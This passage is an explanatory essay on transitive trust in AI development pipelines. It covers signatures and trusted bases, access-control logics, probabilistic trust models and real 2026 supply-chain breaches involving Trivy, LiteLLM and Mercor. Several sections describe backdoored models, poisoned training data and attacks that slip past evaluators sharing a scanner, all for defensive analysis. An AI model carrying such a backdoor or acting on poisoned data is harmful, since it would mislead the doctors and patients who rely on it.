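# Transitive trust in AI development pipelines: formal models, attestation and the smallest trusted base

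## The parties, the artifacts and what has to be trusted

Transitive trust is trust that passes along a chain. If a hospital relies on a software company that relies on a data supplier, the hospital relies on the data supplier too, even if nobody there has heard of it. Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades, because almost all software contains other people's software. AI systems add more links to the chain. They also add model weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, which nobody can inspect the way a programmer reads source code.

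An AI development pipeline is the sequence of steps and parties that turns raw data into a running system. The parties pass each other artifacts, which are stored products such as datasets, training scripts, weight files and container images (software packaged to run the same way on any machine). A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to accept an artifact or a claim about one. Most parties in a pipeline rely on someone upstream in this way.

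### An example pipeline

In an invented but ordinary case, a data vendor, V, pays people to compare pairs of model answers and mark the better one. It sells these judgements, known as preference data, to a lab, L, which uses them in training a base model and releases the weights. A fine-tuner, F, builds a medical assistant by training an adapter for L's base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two run together. F trains it on a dataset, D, using a recipe, R, which covers the script, settings and order of steps. A hospital, H, buys the assistant and runs it on machines owned by a cloud host, C.

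| Party | Hands on | To |
|---|---|---|
| V, data vendor | preference data | L |
| L, lab | base model weights | F, and C, which loads them |
| F, fine-tuner | adapter, and an account of how F made it | H, and C, which loads it |
| C, cloud host | answers computed from base plus adapter | H |
| H, hospital | the assistant | its doctors and patients |

H has contracts with F and C and may have read about L. It has probably never heard of V, although V's judgements helped shape every answer the assistant gives. All five also run software that none of them wrote.

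H would like to know several things about its assistant, and they differ in kind.

An *identity* claim, such as "C serves the weights F released," concerns exact bytes and a named party. It is the simplest sort of claim, but H still can't check it unaided, because H sees only C's answers and never the file.

A *process* claim describes how an artifact was made, such as "F trained the adapter on dataset D from L's base by recipe R." The finished adapter is a list of numbers with no readable record of D, so having the file isn't enough to verify the claim.

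One example of a claim about behaviour is "The assistant has no hidden trigger." This claim rules out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model with a backdoor might give sound dosage advice on every prompt except those that contain one particular phrase. The claim covers all possible inputs, which are too many for ordinary testing to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are about 3 × 10²³ different five-token phrases.

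None of these claims implies another. C may faithfully serve F's file even though F lied about D. F may have followed R exactly but used a dataset to which someone had secretly added poisoned examples.

### Trusting a party and checking it

To check a claim is to replace reliance on a party with reliance on a calculation. Two calculations do most of the work.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. The best general method for finding two files that share a digest needs around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. A digest therefore identifies its file. If H downloads F's adapter from a mirror site and its digest matches the one F announced, H has the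 same bytes F released and doesn't need to trust the mirror.

That works only if the announced digest reached H by a route the attacker doesn't control. If the file and its digest sit on the same web page, whoever replaces one can replace the other. Digital signatures deal with this. F generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a file *m*, F computes

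σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*),

and anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts only if someone holding *sk* signed exactly that file. Without *sk*, forging a signature is infeasible. What H learns is that a holder of the private key signed these bytes. That the key belongs to F is a further assumption, and so is F's having kept it from everyone else. Whether the adapter is any good is another matter again.

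The same regress shows up in practice. *Security Update* (2026), an advisory from the open-source project LiteLLM, gives users two ways to fetch the public key for checking its releases. They can use a commit, a recorded snapshot of source code named by a hash of its contents, or a tag, a readable label such as "v1.83.0" that points to a commit. LiteLLM recommends the commit. The tag is easier to read, but it is safe only as long as nobody moves it to a different commit.

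Checking therefore reduces what H must trust but does not eliminate it. After the digests are compared, H still relies on F, on F keeping its key secure, on SHA-256, and on the computer that did the comparison. Security engineers call what remains the trusted computing base. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, defined it as the totality of protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure can break the policy, whether or not it deserves trust. Components outside the base can misbehave without breaking the policy. Engineers want the base small because they have to get every part of it right.

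The trusted base also depends on the policy. In a hospital records system where only the treating doctor may open a file, the trusted base includes the operating system's kernel and the login program but not the word processor. In a pipeline, each claim likewise has its own trusted base, the components and parties whose correct behaviour the claim depends on, and people are often wrong about what it includes.

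### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026 an attack travelled along a chain of this kind. Mercor, at the far end, is a real example of V. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor used LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM used Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities.

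The attackers began with the scanner, Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), in late February they exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and extracted a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to tamper with the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' build pipelines, moving 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious commits. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

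Pipelines that requested the component by tag now received different code, while those that requested a commit by its hash received the same code as before. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits, so the history looked normal at a glance. They couldn't copy GitHub's signatures, however, and the forged commits were unsigned. The first half of the 204-line replacement script searched for passwords and keys and sent them out. The second half was the real scanner, which then ran as usual and printed the expected results.

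LiteLLM's build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes each new version, ran the scanner Trivy as a safety measure. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a post-mortem by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists the weaknesses they believe let the attack through. The pipeline didn't use a fixed version of Trivy, it held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM as long-lived secrets, and it ran every step in one shared environment. Trivy needed only to read code, but the shared environment let it read the publishing credentials too. This put Trivy in the trusted base for LiteLLM's releases, although nobody had intended that.

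On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload a malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public Python package index, bypassing the project's pipeline. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, says version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. The advisory and FutureSearch both date the compromise to 24 March, but some accounts give 27 March, probably because that is the "last updated" date at the top of the advisory. LiteLLM estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but warns that anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day may be affected. Customers who ran the project's official container image were not affected, because the image specified the exact version of each package it needed.

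Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors dated 25 June, states that the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. The letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool". The scanner was Trivy, one link further up the supply chain.

On 2 April, Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), calling itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were investigating. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to Bindley (2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors'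 data handling*).

It is less clear whether Mercor kept Meta's business after the breach. *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, an undated trade-press article from Teiss, reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. But Mercor (2026) said in a public update on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

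Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic chose Mercor, Mercor chose LiteLLM, and LiteLLM chose Trivy. The security of whatever the labs had entrusted to Mercor therefore depended on a scanner they had not chosen, and on one team having replaced every credential on 1 March. A contract between a lab and its data vendor would not ordinarily mention the scanner or the credentials.

### What the attackers took, and what they may have changed

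The evidence from Mercor points to theft. Mercor says the incident affected sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and had a "very limited" effect on customer information, since many customers have the work done on their own platforms. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken much more, up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan also noted unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked.

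None of this shows that anyone altered a training example. Copying data breaches its confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. If a thief copies V's preference data in the example pipeline, L loses a secret and perhaps a commercial advantage, but its base model stays the same. If an intruder flips a few thousand judgements in V's database so that the worse answer wins, L's base model changes, and so do F's adapter and H's assistant. F's signature would still verify, and C would still be serving the right file.

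Tampering cannot be ruled out. The intruder had six days and a tool built to steal credentials, and credentials that permit reading often permit writing too. Mercor has not said publicly whether anyone altered its data, or whether its investigators checked. If Mercor had recorded a digest of each batch of data on completion, and each lab had kept its own copy of the digests, a simple comparison would show whether any batch finished before 24 March had changed since. It would not show whether batches finished during the intrusion had been altered, or whether the people who wrote the judgements were honest.

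LiteLLM checked its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by downloading them, computing their digests and comparing their contents with the source code they were supposed to come from. It also rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments and began to sign its container images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify for themselves that a release came from LiteLLM.

On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious release through LiteLLM's own publishing system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang 2026) traces the attack to a master key for an internal tool that someone had committed to a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to get a token with an owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, then stole two engineers' tokens. Publishing a release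 normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office, but that week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve one. The attacker pointed the publishing system to a malicious repository, triggered the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The package was downloadable for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted some 49,000 downloads (Martin 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

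In March the malicious packages never passed through LiteLLM's pipeline, so a signature that only the pipeline could make would have exposed them. In October the pipeline built and published the package. The identity claim, that LiteLLM had put out this release, was true, but users cared about the process claim, that the release came from LiteLLM's own source code. That claim was false, and checking the publisher's identity could not have revealed this.

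## Rules for passing on authority: certificates and delegation

The October attacker satisfied LiteLLM's release rule with two engineers' stolen tokens. Anyone who writes such a rule needs to know who can satisfy it, including people several steps removed. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have approached this problem by writing the rules in formal logic and deriving the consequences.

### Trust, reliance and consent

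Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that A does not necessarily trust C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. If trust worked that way, B could add parties to the list of those A trusts without A's consent, and perhaps without A's knowledge, so A could not keep the list short.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) showed that the usual proof of transitivity wrongly assumes a speaker says the same thing to different listeners. On Christianson's definition, A trusts B about a statement *s* if A believes *s* whenever A believes that B says *s*. Suppose A trusts B about *s*, B trusts C about *s*, and A hears C say *s*. In the proof, B would believe *s* on hearing this, and A respects B's judgement, so A should believe *s* too. This assumes that C also says *s* to B. The argument never uses B's honesty, so it would work just as well if B were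 a liar.

In Christianson's counterexample to transitive trust, Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol, who holds the backup key to his cloud account. Carol is about to lose power for good while Bob is offline. She can either broadcast the key so that Bob still has it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. Bob's policy determines which she does, but Alice doesn't know the policy. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string. Bob knows this message means that Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice trusted Carol because Bob does, she would wrongly believe that the string is Bob's key. Her trust in Bob is still sound, because Bob has told her nothing.

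The example pipeline could produce the same error without any deceit. L and V may have agreed to call a batch of preference data "finished" once it has all its labels, before L screens it for planted examples. L is then right to trust V's report that a batch is finished, but H would be wrong to trust it if H took "finished" to mean "ready to use".

People often say "transitive trust" when they mean transitive reliance. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) separates the two. If A relies on B for something and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A agrees or even knows. Reliance is a matter of what would break, while trust, for Harbison, is a position A takes as a substitute for knowledge it lacks. Mercor's customers relied on Trivy in March, but they had never decided to trust it. H can control whose statements it accepts, but no rule about signatures can stop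 it from relying on V, because V's judgements have already shaped the model.

PGP, an email encryption program, lets each user decide whose signatures to trust. Users sign one another's public keys, and each user marks the people they accept as "introducers", whose signature on a stranger's key counts as evidence. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy's *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996) points out that if A fully trusts B as an introducer and B fully trusts C, A does not automatically trust C. A cautious user can require signatures from two fully trusted introducers, while a less cautious one can accept one, or two from marginally trusted introducers. Ueli Maurer's calculus of trust replaces this rough scale with probabilities.

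### "Says", "controls" and "speaks for"

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out a small logic for deciding whether to grant a request. Its principals can be people, machines, groups or cryptographic keys.

- *A says s* means that A makes the statement *s*. When A is a key, it means that a signature on *s* verifies under that key.
- *A controls s* is shorthand for "if A says *s*, then *s*". Whoever adopts this formula trusts A on *s*.
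- *A speaks for B*, written A ⇒ B, means that whatever A says counts as said by B too. A key speaks for its owner, and a member can speak for a group.

Besides ordinary logic, the main rules are these:

1. If A says (*s* → *t*) and A says *s*, then A says *t*.
2. If A ⇒ B and A says *s*, then B says *s*.

"Speaks for" is transitive by construction. The logic has a joint principal A ∧ B, which says only what A and B both say, and it defines A ⇒ B as A = A ∧ B. In other words, requiring B's agreement on top of A's changes nothing, because B already agrees to everything A says. Suppose A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C. Then

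A ∧ C = (A ∧ B) ∧ C = A ∧ (B ∧ C) = A ∧ B = A,

which is the definition of A ⇒ C.

This doesn't contradict Christianson and Harbison, because trust is a different relation. Suppose A assumes that B controls *s*, B says that C controls *s*, and C says *s*. By rule 1, B would be committed to *s* if B also said that C says *s*. B hasn't said this, so the derivation stops. This is the gap in Christianson's faulty proof, where A knows what C said but has no statement from B about it.

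Since "speaks for" chains automatically, the important decision is who may create a new link. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) adopted the handoff axiom: if A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. They justified it by observing that B could otherwise ask A to say each thing directly, with the same effect as long as A is competent and available. The axiom also lets every delegate appoint further delegates, because if A′ already speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

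A year later, Abadi and colleagues decided against a general axiom of this kind, noting that if A is a group, the axiom would let any member add new members. They thought it reasonable in many particular cases, but left policy writers to assume it case by case.

They also described a form of delegation that keeps the chain visible. When A delegates to B, B's requests come from a compound principal, "B for A". If B then delegates to C, C's requests come from "C for (B for A)". A file server can then refuse requests that a user has delegated to a workstation known to be malicious, even though it would have granted them if the user had made them directly. However, someone has to list the acceptable combinations.

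### Certification authorities and limits on chains

A public key infrastructure is the system of certificates that lets strangers find out whose key is whose. In the logic it is a special case with a few fixed assumptions. Suppose H wants F's public key, K_F, and relies on a certification authority, S, with public key K_S. H assumes

K_S ⇒ S, and S controls (K_F ⇒ F).

The certificate is the signed statement K_S says (K_F ⇒ F). The first assumption and rule 2 give S says (K_F ⇒ F), and the second assumption then gives K_F ⇒ F. Anything that verifies under K_F now counts as said by F. K_S is H's root of trust, which means that H trusts it by assumption, and no certificate can replace that assumption.

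One authority can't know everybody, so authorities certify other authorities. The original plan for X.509, the standard certificate format, was a single global tree of authorities. Christianson objected that such a tree greatly enlarges the trusted set. If H's authority doesn't know F, H has to trust its own authority, the authority above it, and the authority below that one on F's side. H can't tell in advance which branch the next supplier will be on, so in effect it trusts every authority in the tree. Blaze and colleagues objected that the same design often forces competitors to trust each other, at least indirectly.

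In current X.509 certificates, an issuer can limit the authority it passes on. A flag records whether the holder of a key may act as an authority. A path length caps the number of further intermediate authorities, so a holder with a cap of zero can certify end users but can't create another authority. Name constraints restrict all later certificates in the chain to a set of names, such as addresses in one hospital's domain. The flag separates accepting that a key belongs to Alice from trusting Alice to certify that another key belongs to Bob. Szabo, in *Delegation and Agreement Based Certification Policy*, thought loose talk of "trust" obscures this distinction.

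These limits apply to names and the authorities that vouch for them, not to what a named party may do. *X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke et al., 2004) adapts the format so that the holder of an ordinary certificate, not only an authority, can pass on restricted rights by signing a proxy certificate. The holder of a proxy certificate can then sign another.

Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999), went further and designed certificates whose main purpose is to grant permissions. A certificate can attach a permission directly to a key, so nobody has to look up a name first. For passing a permission on, *SPKI Certificate Theory* considers no control, a yes-or-no setting, and an integer limit on how many times it can be passed on. It chooses the yes-or-no setting, so each permission is granted either with or without the right to pass it on.

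An integer limits only how long a chain can get, so a fine-tuner with a depth of one can still appoint a thousand contractors. No setting stops a key holder from lending out the private key. With the yes-or-no setting, an honest issuer must decide, each time it delegates, whether the recipient may appoint others.

Delegation chains can also expire. Lampson and colleagues gave every premise a lifetime, so a conclusion expires as soon as any of its premises does. With a 90-day lifetime, the master key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke would have expired more than a month before the October attacker used it.

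### PolicyMaker and KeyNote

After verifying a certificate chain, an application must still decide what the named party is allowed to do. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues described applications that checked the signatures, looked for a path to a trusted authority, extracted a name, and then looked that name up in their own databases of who may do what. Certificates did not help with this last step, which was the purpose of the whole process, so each application had to solve it separately.

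"Decentralized Trust Management" (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) proposes merging the step that identifies a key's holder with the step that checks what the holder may do. Its prototype, PolicyMaker, takes a local policy, a set of signed credentials and a description of an action, and checks whether the credentials satisfy the policy for that action. Each policy statement or credential links a source to a key through a filter, a small program that accepts or rejects descriptions of actions. PolicyMaker looks for a chain of these links from the local policy to the requesting key, in which every filter accepts the action.

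In one example, an email user's policy accepts Bob's key for any message whose header gives Bob Labs as the organisation. Bob signs a credential for Alice's key, with a filter that requires the sender to be Alice. A message signed with Alice's key from "Alice, Bob Labs" passes both the user's filter and Bob's. One from "Alice, Matt Labs" fails the user's filter, and one from "John, Bob Labs" fails Bob's. Nobody on a chain can pass on more authority than they received, because every earlier filter still applies. A policy can also limit how many times authority may be passed on.

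Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues turned the idea into a standard language in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (1999). A KeyNote statement names an authorizer, one or more licensees and the conditions under which the licence applies. The local administrator controls the root of trust, a principal called POLICY that may do anything. In the simplest case, a request succeeds if a chain of one or more licences leads from POLICY to the requesting key and the conditions of every licence are met.

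So a KeyNote licensee can delegate by default. The conditions restrict the kinds of action but not the number of people who can end up performing them. A writer who wants only one key to act can add a condition on which key made the request, since KeyNote supplies that as an attribute. Simplified, a licence from L that only F can use looks like this:

```
Authorizer:  L_key
Licensees:   F_key
Conditions:  artifact == "adapter" && field == "medical"
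             && _ACTION_AUTHORIZERS == F_key;
```

Without the last line, anyone F licensed could publish medical adapters too.

Both systems are monotonic, so adding a credential can only widen what they allow and removing one can only narrow it. If a credential gets lost on the network, H may refuse a good adapter, but the loss won't make it accept a bad one. But nobody can issue a credential that takes a permission away. For revocation, Blaze and colleagues suggested that a permission should also require a recent signed notice that the key is still good. An attacker who blocks the notices can then only cause refusals.

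### F's adapter, with re-delegation off and on

Suppose the lab L keeps a group M of parties it allows to publish medical adapters for its base model. Let ok(*d*) mean "the adapter with digest *d* is an authorised medical adapter for L's model". H will install an adapter file with digest *d* if it can derive ok(*d*). F has released an adapter with digest *d*₁.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
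|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_L ⇒ L | H's assumption: this is L's key |
| 2 | L controls (K ⇒ M), for any key K | H's assumption: L decides who is in M |
| 3 | M controls ok(*d*), for any digest *d* | H's assumption: members of M may authorise adapters |
| 4 | K_L says (K_F ⇒ M) | a certificate that L signed for F |
| 5 | K_F says ok(*d*₁) | F's signature |
| 6 | L says (K_F ⇒ M) | lines 1 and 4 |
| 7 | K_F ⇒ M | lines 2 and 6 |
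| 8 | M says ok(*d*₁) | lines 5 and 7 |
| 9 | ok(*d*₁) | lines 3 and 8 |

H accepts the adapter. It doesn't matter who delivered the certificate, because H can check L's signature itself. Lampson and colleagues made this a design principle. A system may search distant, untrusted servers for credentials, as long as the small program that checks them is sound. They wrote that, with the right organisation, only that program and the relevant encryption mechanism and keys belong to the trusted computing base. Checking an argument like this one is easy, though finding one can be hard. Abadi and colleagues found that no algorithm can decide every formula in their calculus of principals, so they had to restrict the policies people can write to get a fast decision procedure.

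Now F hires a contractor, W, and signs a certificate for W's key: K_F says (K_W ⇒ M). W signs its own adapter, with digest *d*₂. Line 7 gives M says (K_W ⇒ M), but H can conclude that K_W ⇒ M only if it assumes that M controls its own membership. H hasn't assumed this, so F can't re-delegate its authority to W, and H rejects *d*₂.

To switch it on, H adds one assumption:

10. M controls (K ⇒ M), for any key K.

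This is the handoff axiom for the group M. With it, we can derive K_W ⇒ M, then M says ok(*d*₂), and then ok(*d*₂). H therefore installs an adapter from a company that neither H nor L has heard of.

Suppose a thief copies W's private key and uses it to sign an adapter with a backdoor. L's signature on F's certificate, F's signature on W's certificate and the thief's signature on the adapter all verify, and every step of the reasoning is valid. W could also have appointed others, who could have appointed more, so H's assumptions don't limit the number of keys that can put an adapter into the hospital. H did consent to line 10, but few people who install a verification tool would realise they had agreed to anything like this, and Christianson and Harbison's complaint applies fully.

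Conditions wouldn't have helped, because the thief's adapter is a medical adapter. A depth limit of one would have admitted W but not anyone W appointed. Turning off re-delegation stops W from signing, but F can still sign W's adapter with its own key, even without looking at it. H is better off then, because the signature comes from a company it has a contract with.

### What a valid signature leaves open

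Lines 1 to 9 don't mention the contents of the adapter, so the derivation would be the same if F had trained it on poisoned data. These logics determine who may make a statement, not whether the statement is true. H takes its truth on assumption, since under line 3 H believes whatever M says about which adapters are fit to publish.

The premises about keys can be false too. Lampson and colleagues state that their theory can't establish that a message came over a given channel, and they assume such facts. As with any signature, line 5 shows only that someone used F's private key. Abadi and colleagues set aside timestamps, so their logic can't detect when an attacker replays an old message, and an engineer has to handle that in the protocol.

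H can apply the same reasoning to claims about how an artifact was made. F signs "I trained this adapter on dataset D by recipe R", H assumes that F controls statements of this sort, and H concludes that F trained the adapter that way. If F lied, the conclusion is false even though H's reasoning is valid. Signed-provenance schemes such as in-toto and SLSA standardize the format of such claims.

F may also be sincere and wrong. Harbison gives the example of a financial officer who is undoubtedly honest but whose figures tend to need correcting after a long lunch. Christianson therefore separates trust in honesty from trust in competence. If H trusts F's honesty, then when F says *s*, H believes that F believes *s*. H must also trust F's competence before it can believe *s*. F is probably competent to report which dataset it loaded, since it did the loading. It is much less able to vouch for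 "The assistant has no hidden trigger", which ordinary testing can't settle, so its signature on that claim is better evidence of F's belief than of the claim's truth.

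## Measuring a chain of trust and defining a trusted base

The derivation of ok(*d*₁) gives H a yes or a no, but H will be more certain of some assumptions than others. It may have checked L's key in person but know only by reputation how carefully L certifies fine-tuners. Maurer (1996), in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, attached probabilities to assumptions like these. The method also gives "trusted base" a precise meaning that doesn't depend on the probabilities.

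### Four statements and two rules

Maurer's model describes what one user can conclude about other people's public keys. With H as the user, it has four kinds of statement:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Aut(H, X) | H believes that its copy of X's public key really is X's |
| Trust(H, X, *i*) | H trusts X at level *i* |
| Cert(X, Y) | H holds a certificate for Y's key, apparently from X |
| Rec(X, Y, *i*) | H holds a recommendation of Y at level *i*, apparently from X |

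Trust at level 1 means that H relies on X to certify keys correctly. At level 2, H also relies on X to recommend other certifiers, at level 3 to recommend recommenders, and so on. Each level includes the ones below it. H's own beliefs and the documents it has collected make up its initial view, and two rules extend that view:

1. From Aut(H, X), Trust(H, X, 1) and Cert(X, Y), H derives Aut(H, Y).
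2. From Aut(H, X), Trust(H, X, *i* + 1) and Rec(X, Y, *i*), H derives Trust(H, Y, *i*).

Suppose H has L's key and trusts L at level 2. L has certified F's key and recommended F at level 1, and F has certified the key of its contractor, W. Rule 1 gives H an authentic key for F, rule 2 gives H level-1 trust in F, and rule 1 then gives H an authentic key for W. If H had trusted L only at level 1, it could have authenticated F's key but not W's. The levels therefore limit the chain's depth, as in X.509, except that H sets the limit instead of the issuer.

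The rules also block a circular argument. Suppose H has X's key but no reason to trust X, and trusts Y at level 2 but doesn't have Y's key. H then receives a recommendation of X in Y's name and a certificate for Y's key from X. Each document seems to support the other, but H can't verify Y's signature without Y's key, so a dishonest X could have fabricated both without Y's knowledge. Rule 2 requires Aut(H, Y) before H can use the recommendation, and H can't get that without already trusting X.

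### A probability for the conclusion

Maurer rejected writing probabilities into the rules, with each step computing a confidence for its conclusion from the confidence in its premises, because the result would generally depend on the order in which H applied the rules. Parties who certified one another in a circle could also inflate one another's scores.

Maurer instead left the rules alone and made the initial view uncertain. Imagine a random draw that includes or omits each of H's statements with the probability H assigns to it. The *confidence value* of a conclusion is the probability that H can derive it from whatever the draw included. To compute it, H lists the minimal sets of statements that yield the conclusion, meaning sets that would no longer yield it if any member were missing. The confidence value is the probability that at least one of these sets is complete. For two sets V₁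 and V₂,

conf = P(V₁) + P(V₂) − P(V₁ ∪ V₂),

where P(V) is the probability that the draw includes everything in V.

In Maurer's example, Alice has confidence 0.9 in X's key and 0.7 in X as a certifier, and X's certificate for Bob's key has confidence 0.8. Multiplying these gives her a confidence of 0.504 in Bob's key through X. A separate path through Y, with values of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, gives 0.612. The two paths share nothing, so the combined confidence is 0.504 + 0.612 − 0.504 × 0.612 = 0.808.

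If X and Y both certify an intermediary, Z, and only Z certifies Bob, the confidence value falls, because every path passes through Z. With 0.7 for Z's trustworthiness and 0.95 for its certificate, it is 0.808 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.537. More certificates among the same people don't help much either. Starting from the two separate paths, a certificate from X for Y's key raises the value only from 0.808 to 0.825. A third path through someone new, with 0.8 for each of its three statements, raises it to 0.906.

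Exact calculation becomes infeasible when there are many minimal sets, because each additional set can double the work. H can ignore the sets that contribute little. This gives an underestimate, which is safer than an overestimate.

### Supports and single points of failure

The minimal sets are useful even to someone who doesn't believe in the probabilities. The following are working definitions built on Maurer's sets, not standard terms from the literature:

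- A *support* of a claim is a minimal set of assumptions from which H can derive the claim. The assumptions may concern keys, people, machines or algorithms.
- The *trusted base* of a claim consists of every component that appears in a support H relies on.
- A component is a *single point of failure* if it appears in all of those supports.

Take the identity claim "*d*₁ is the digest of the adapter F released". H verifies F's signature through L's certificate. It also telephones an engineer it knows at F, who reads out the digest. These two checks give two supports:

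| Assumption | Signature | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| L's key is genuine and L certified F's key correctly | needed | |
| Nobody but F can sign with F's key | needed | |
| The voice on the phone is the engineer's | | needed |
| F's own copy of the adapter is the one it meant to release | needed | needed |
| SHA-256 and H's checking computer work | needed | needed |

If every assumption in a support is true, the claim is true. So if both checks succeed but the claim is false, each support contains at least one false assumption. An attacker who wants H to install a substitute must therefore make at least one assumption in each support false. The attacker could do this by stealing F's signing key and imitating the engineer. Tampering with either F's own copy or H's computer would also be enough, because both supports assume that neither has been tampered with.

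This protection exists only if H requires both checks. If H will install the adapter after either a valid signature or a reassuring phone call, the attacker can fake whichever is easier, so adding the second route makes H less safe. The high confidence values from parallel paths likewise assume that H holds the evidence from every path.

The phone call also makes the trusted base longer, since H now relies on recognising a voice. A claim can therefore be safer even though its trusted base is longer. Counting how many things an attacker has to break is more informative than counting the components in the base, and the closest scrutiny should go to any component whose compromise alone would defeat the claim.

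### Four parties, two evaluators and a scanner

Suppose H can rely on its assistant only if V, L, F and C all did their jobs properly, and H assigns a probability of 0.95 to each having done so. The only support contains all four parties, so the confidence value is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Each party is a single point of failure, and H cannot raise the confidence value by collecting more signatures from them.

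H therefore hires two outside evaluators to look for hidden triggers, and both report finding none. H gives each evaluator a 0.9 chance of being reliable, meaning that it would never pass a model with a trigger. (This is generous, because ordinary testing can settle so little.) If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

Then H learns that both evaluators use the same open-source scanner, and that a compromised copy would hide the trigger from either of them. H gives the scanner 0.95. The supports are now {evaluator 1, scanner} and {evaluator 2, scanner}, with a probability of 0.855 each. Both are complete with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.7695, so the confidence value is

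0.855 + 0.855 − 0.7695 ≈ 0.94.

If H had treated the two supports as independent, it would have got 0.98, because it would have counted one scanner as two. Hiring more evaluators who use the same scanner can never raise the correct figure above 0.95.

A drop from 0.99 to 0.94 understates the change for an attacker. Suppose it takes 100 units of effort to corrupt either evaluator and 20 to compromise the scanner. The attacker used to need 200 units and now needs only 20. Trivy occupied much the same position in March. So did LiteLLM's unrevoked master key in October, because it led the attacker to both identities the release rule required.

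Maurer distinguishes dependencies that the model captures by itself, such as one certificate appearing in two paths, from correlations between parties, such as two certifiers who work for the same organisation. Someone has to add the correlations to the model, and the size of a complete description grows exponentially with the number of parties. H would find out about the shared scanner only by asking the evaluators what software they run.

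Correlated failures are common where there is an attacker. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a count by Koi Security of malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, in the marketplace of the agent framework OpenClaw. Of the 2,857 skills then listed, 341 were malicious, and 335 of those came from a single campaign. Treating skills as independent draws gives a 0.88 chance that a given skill is clean and a chance under 2% that two are both malicious, but the second figure does not apply to two skills from the same campaign, since both are malicious.

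### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 in F could mean that half of F's past adapters were faulty, or that H knows nothing about F. Maurer's model doesn't distinguish these cases and has no statement for "F is unreliable". Audun Jøsang's subjective logic does both. In Jøsang (1999), *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, an *opinion* about a statement consists of three numbers, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

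ω = (*b*, *d*, *u*), with *b* + *d* + *u* = 1.

Jøsang illustrates this with two urns of red and black balls. One holds 50 of each, so the opinion that a ball drawn from it will be red is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The other holds 100 balls in an unknown ratio, so the opinion is (0, 0, 1). Someone forced to bet would treat the odds as even for both urns, but they have evidence for even odds only for the first.

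Opinions can come from track records. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) turns *r* good observations and *s* bad ones into an opinion by setting *n* = *r* + *s* + 2 and taking

*b* = *r*/*n*, *d* = *s*/*n*, *u* = 2/*n*.

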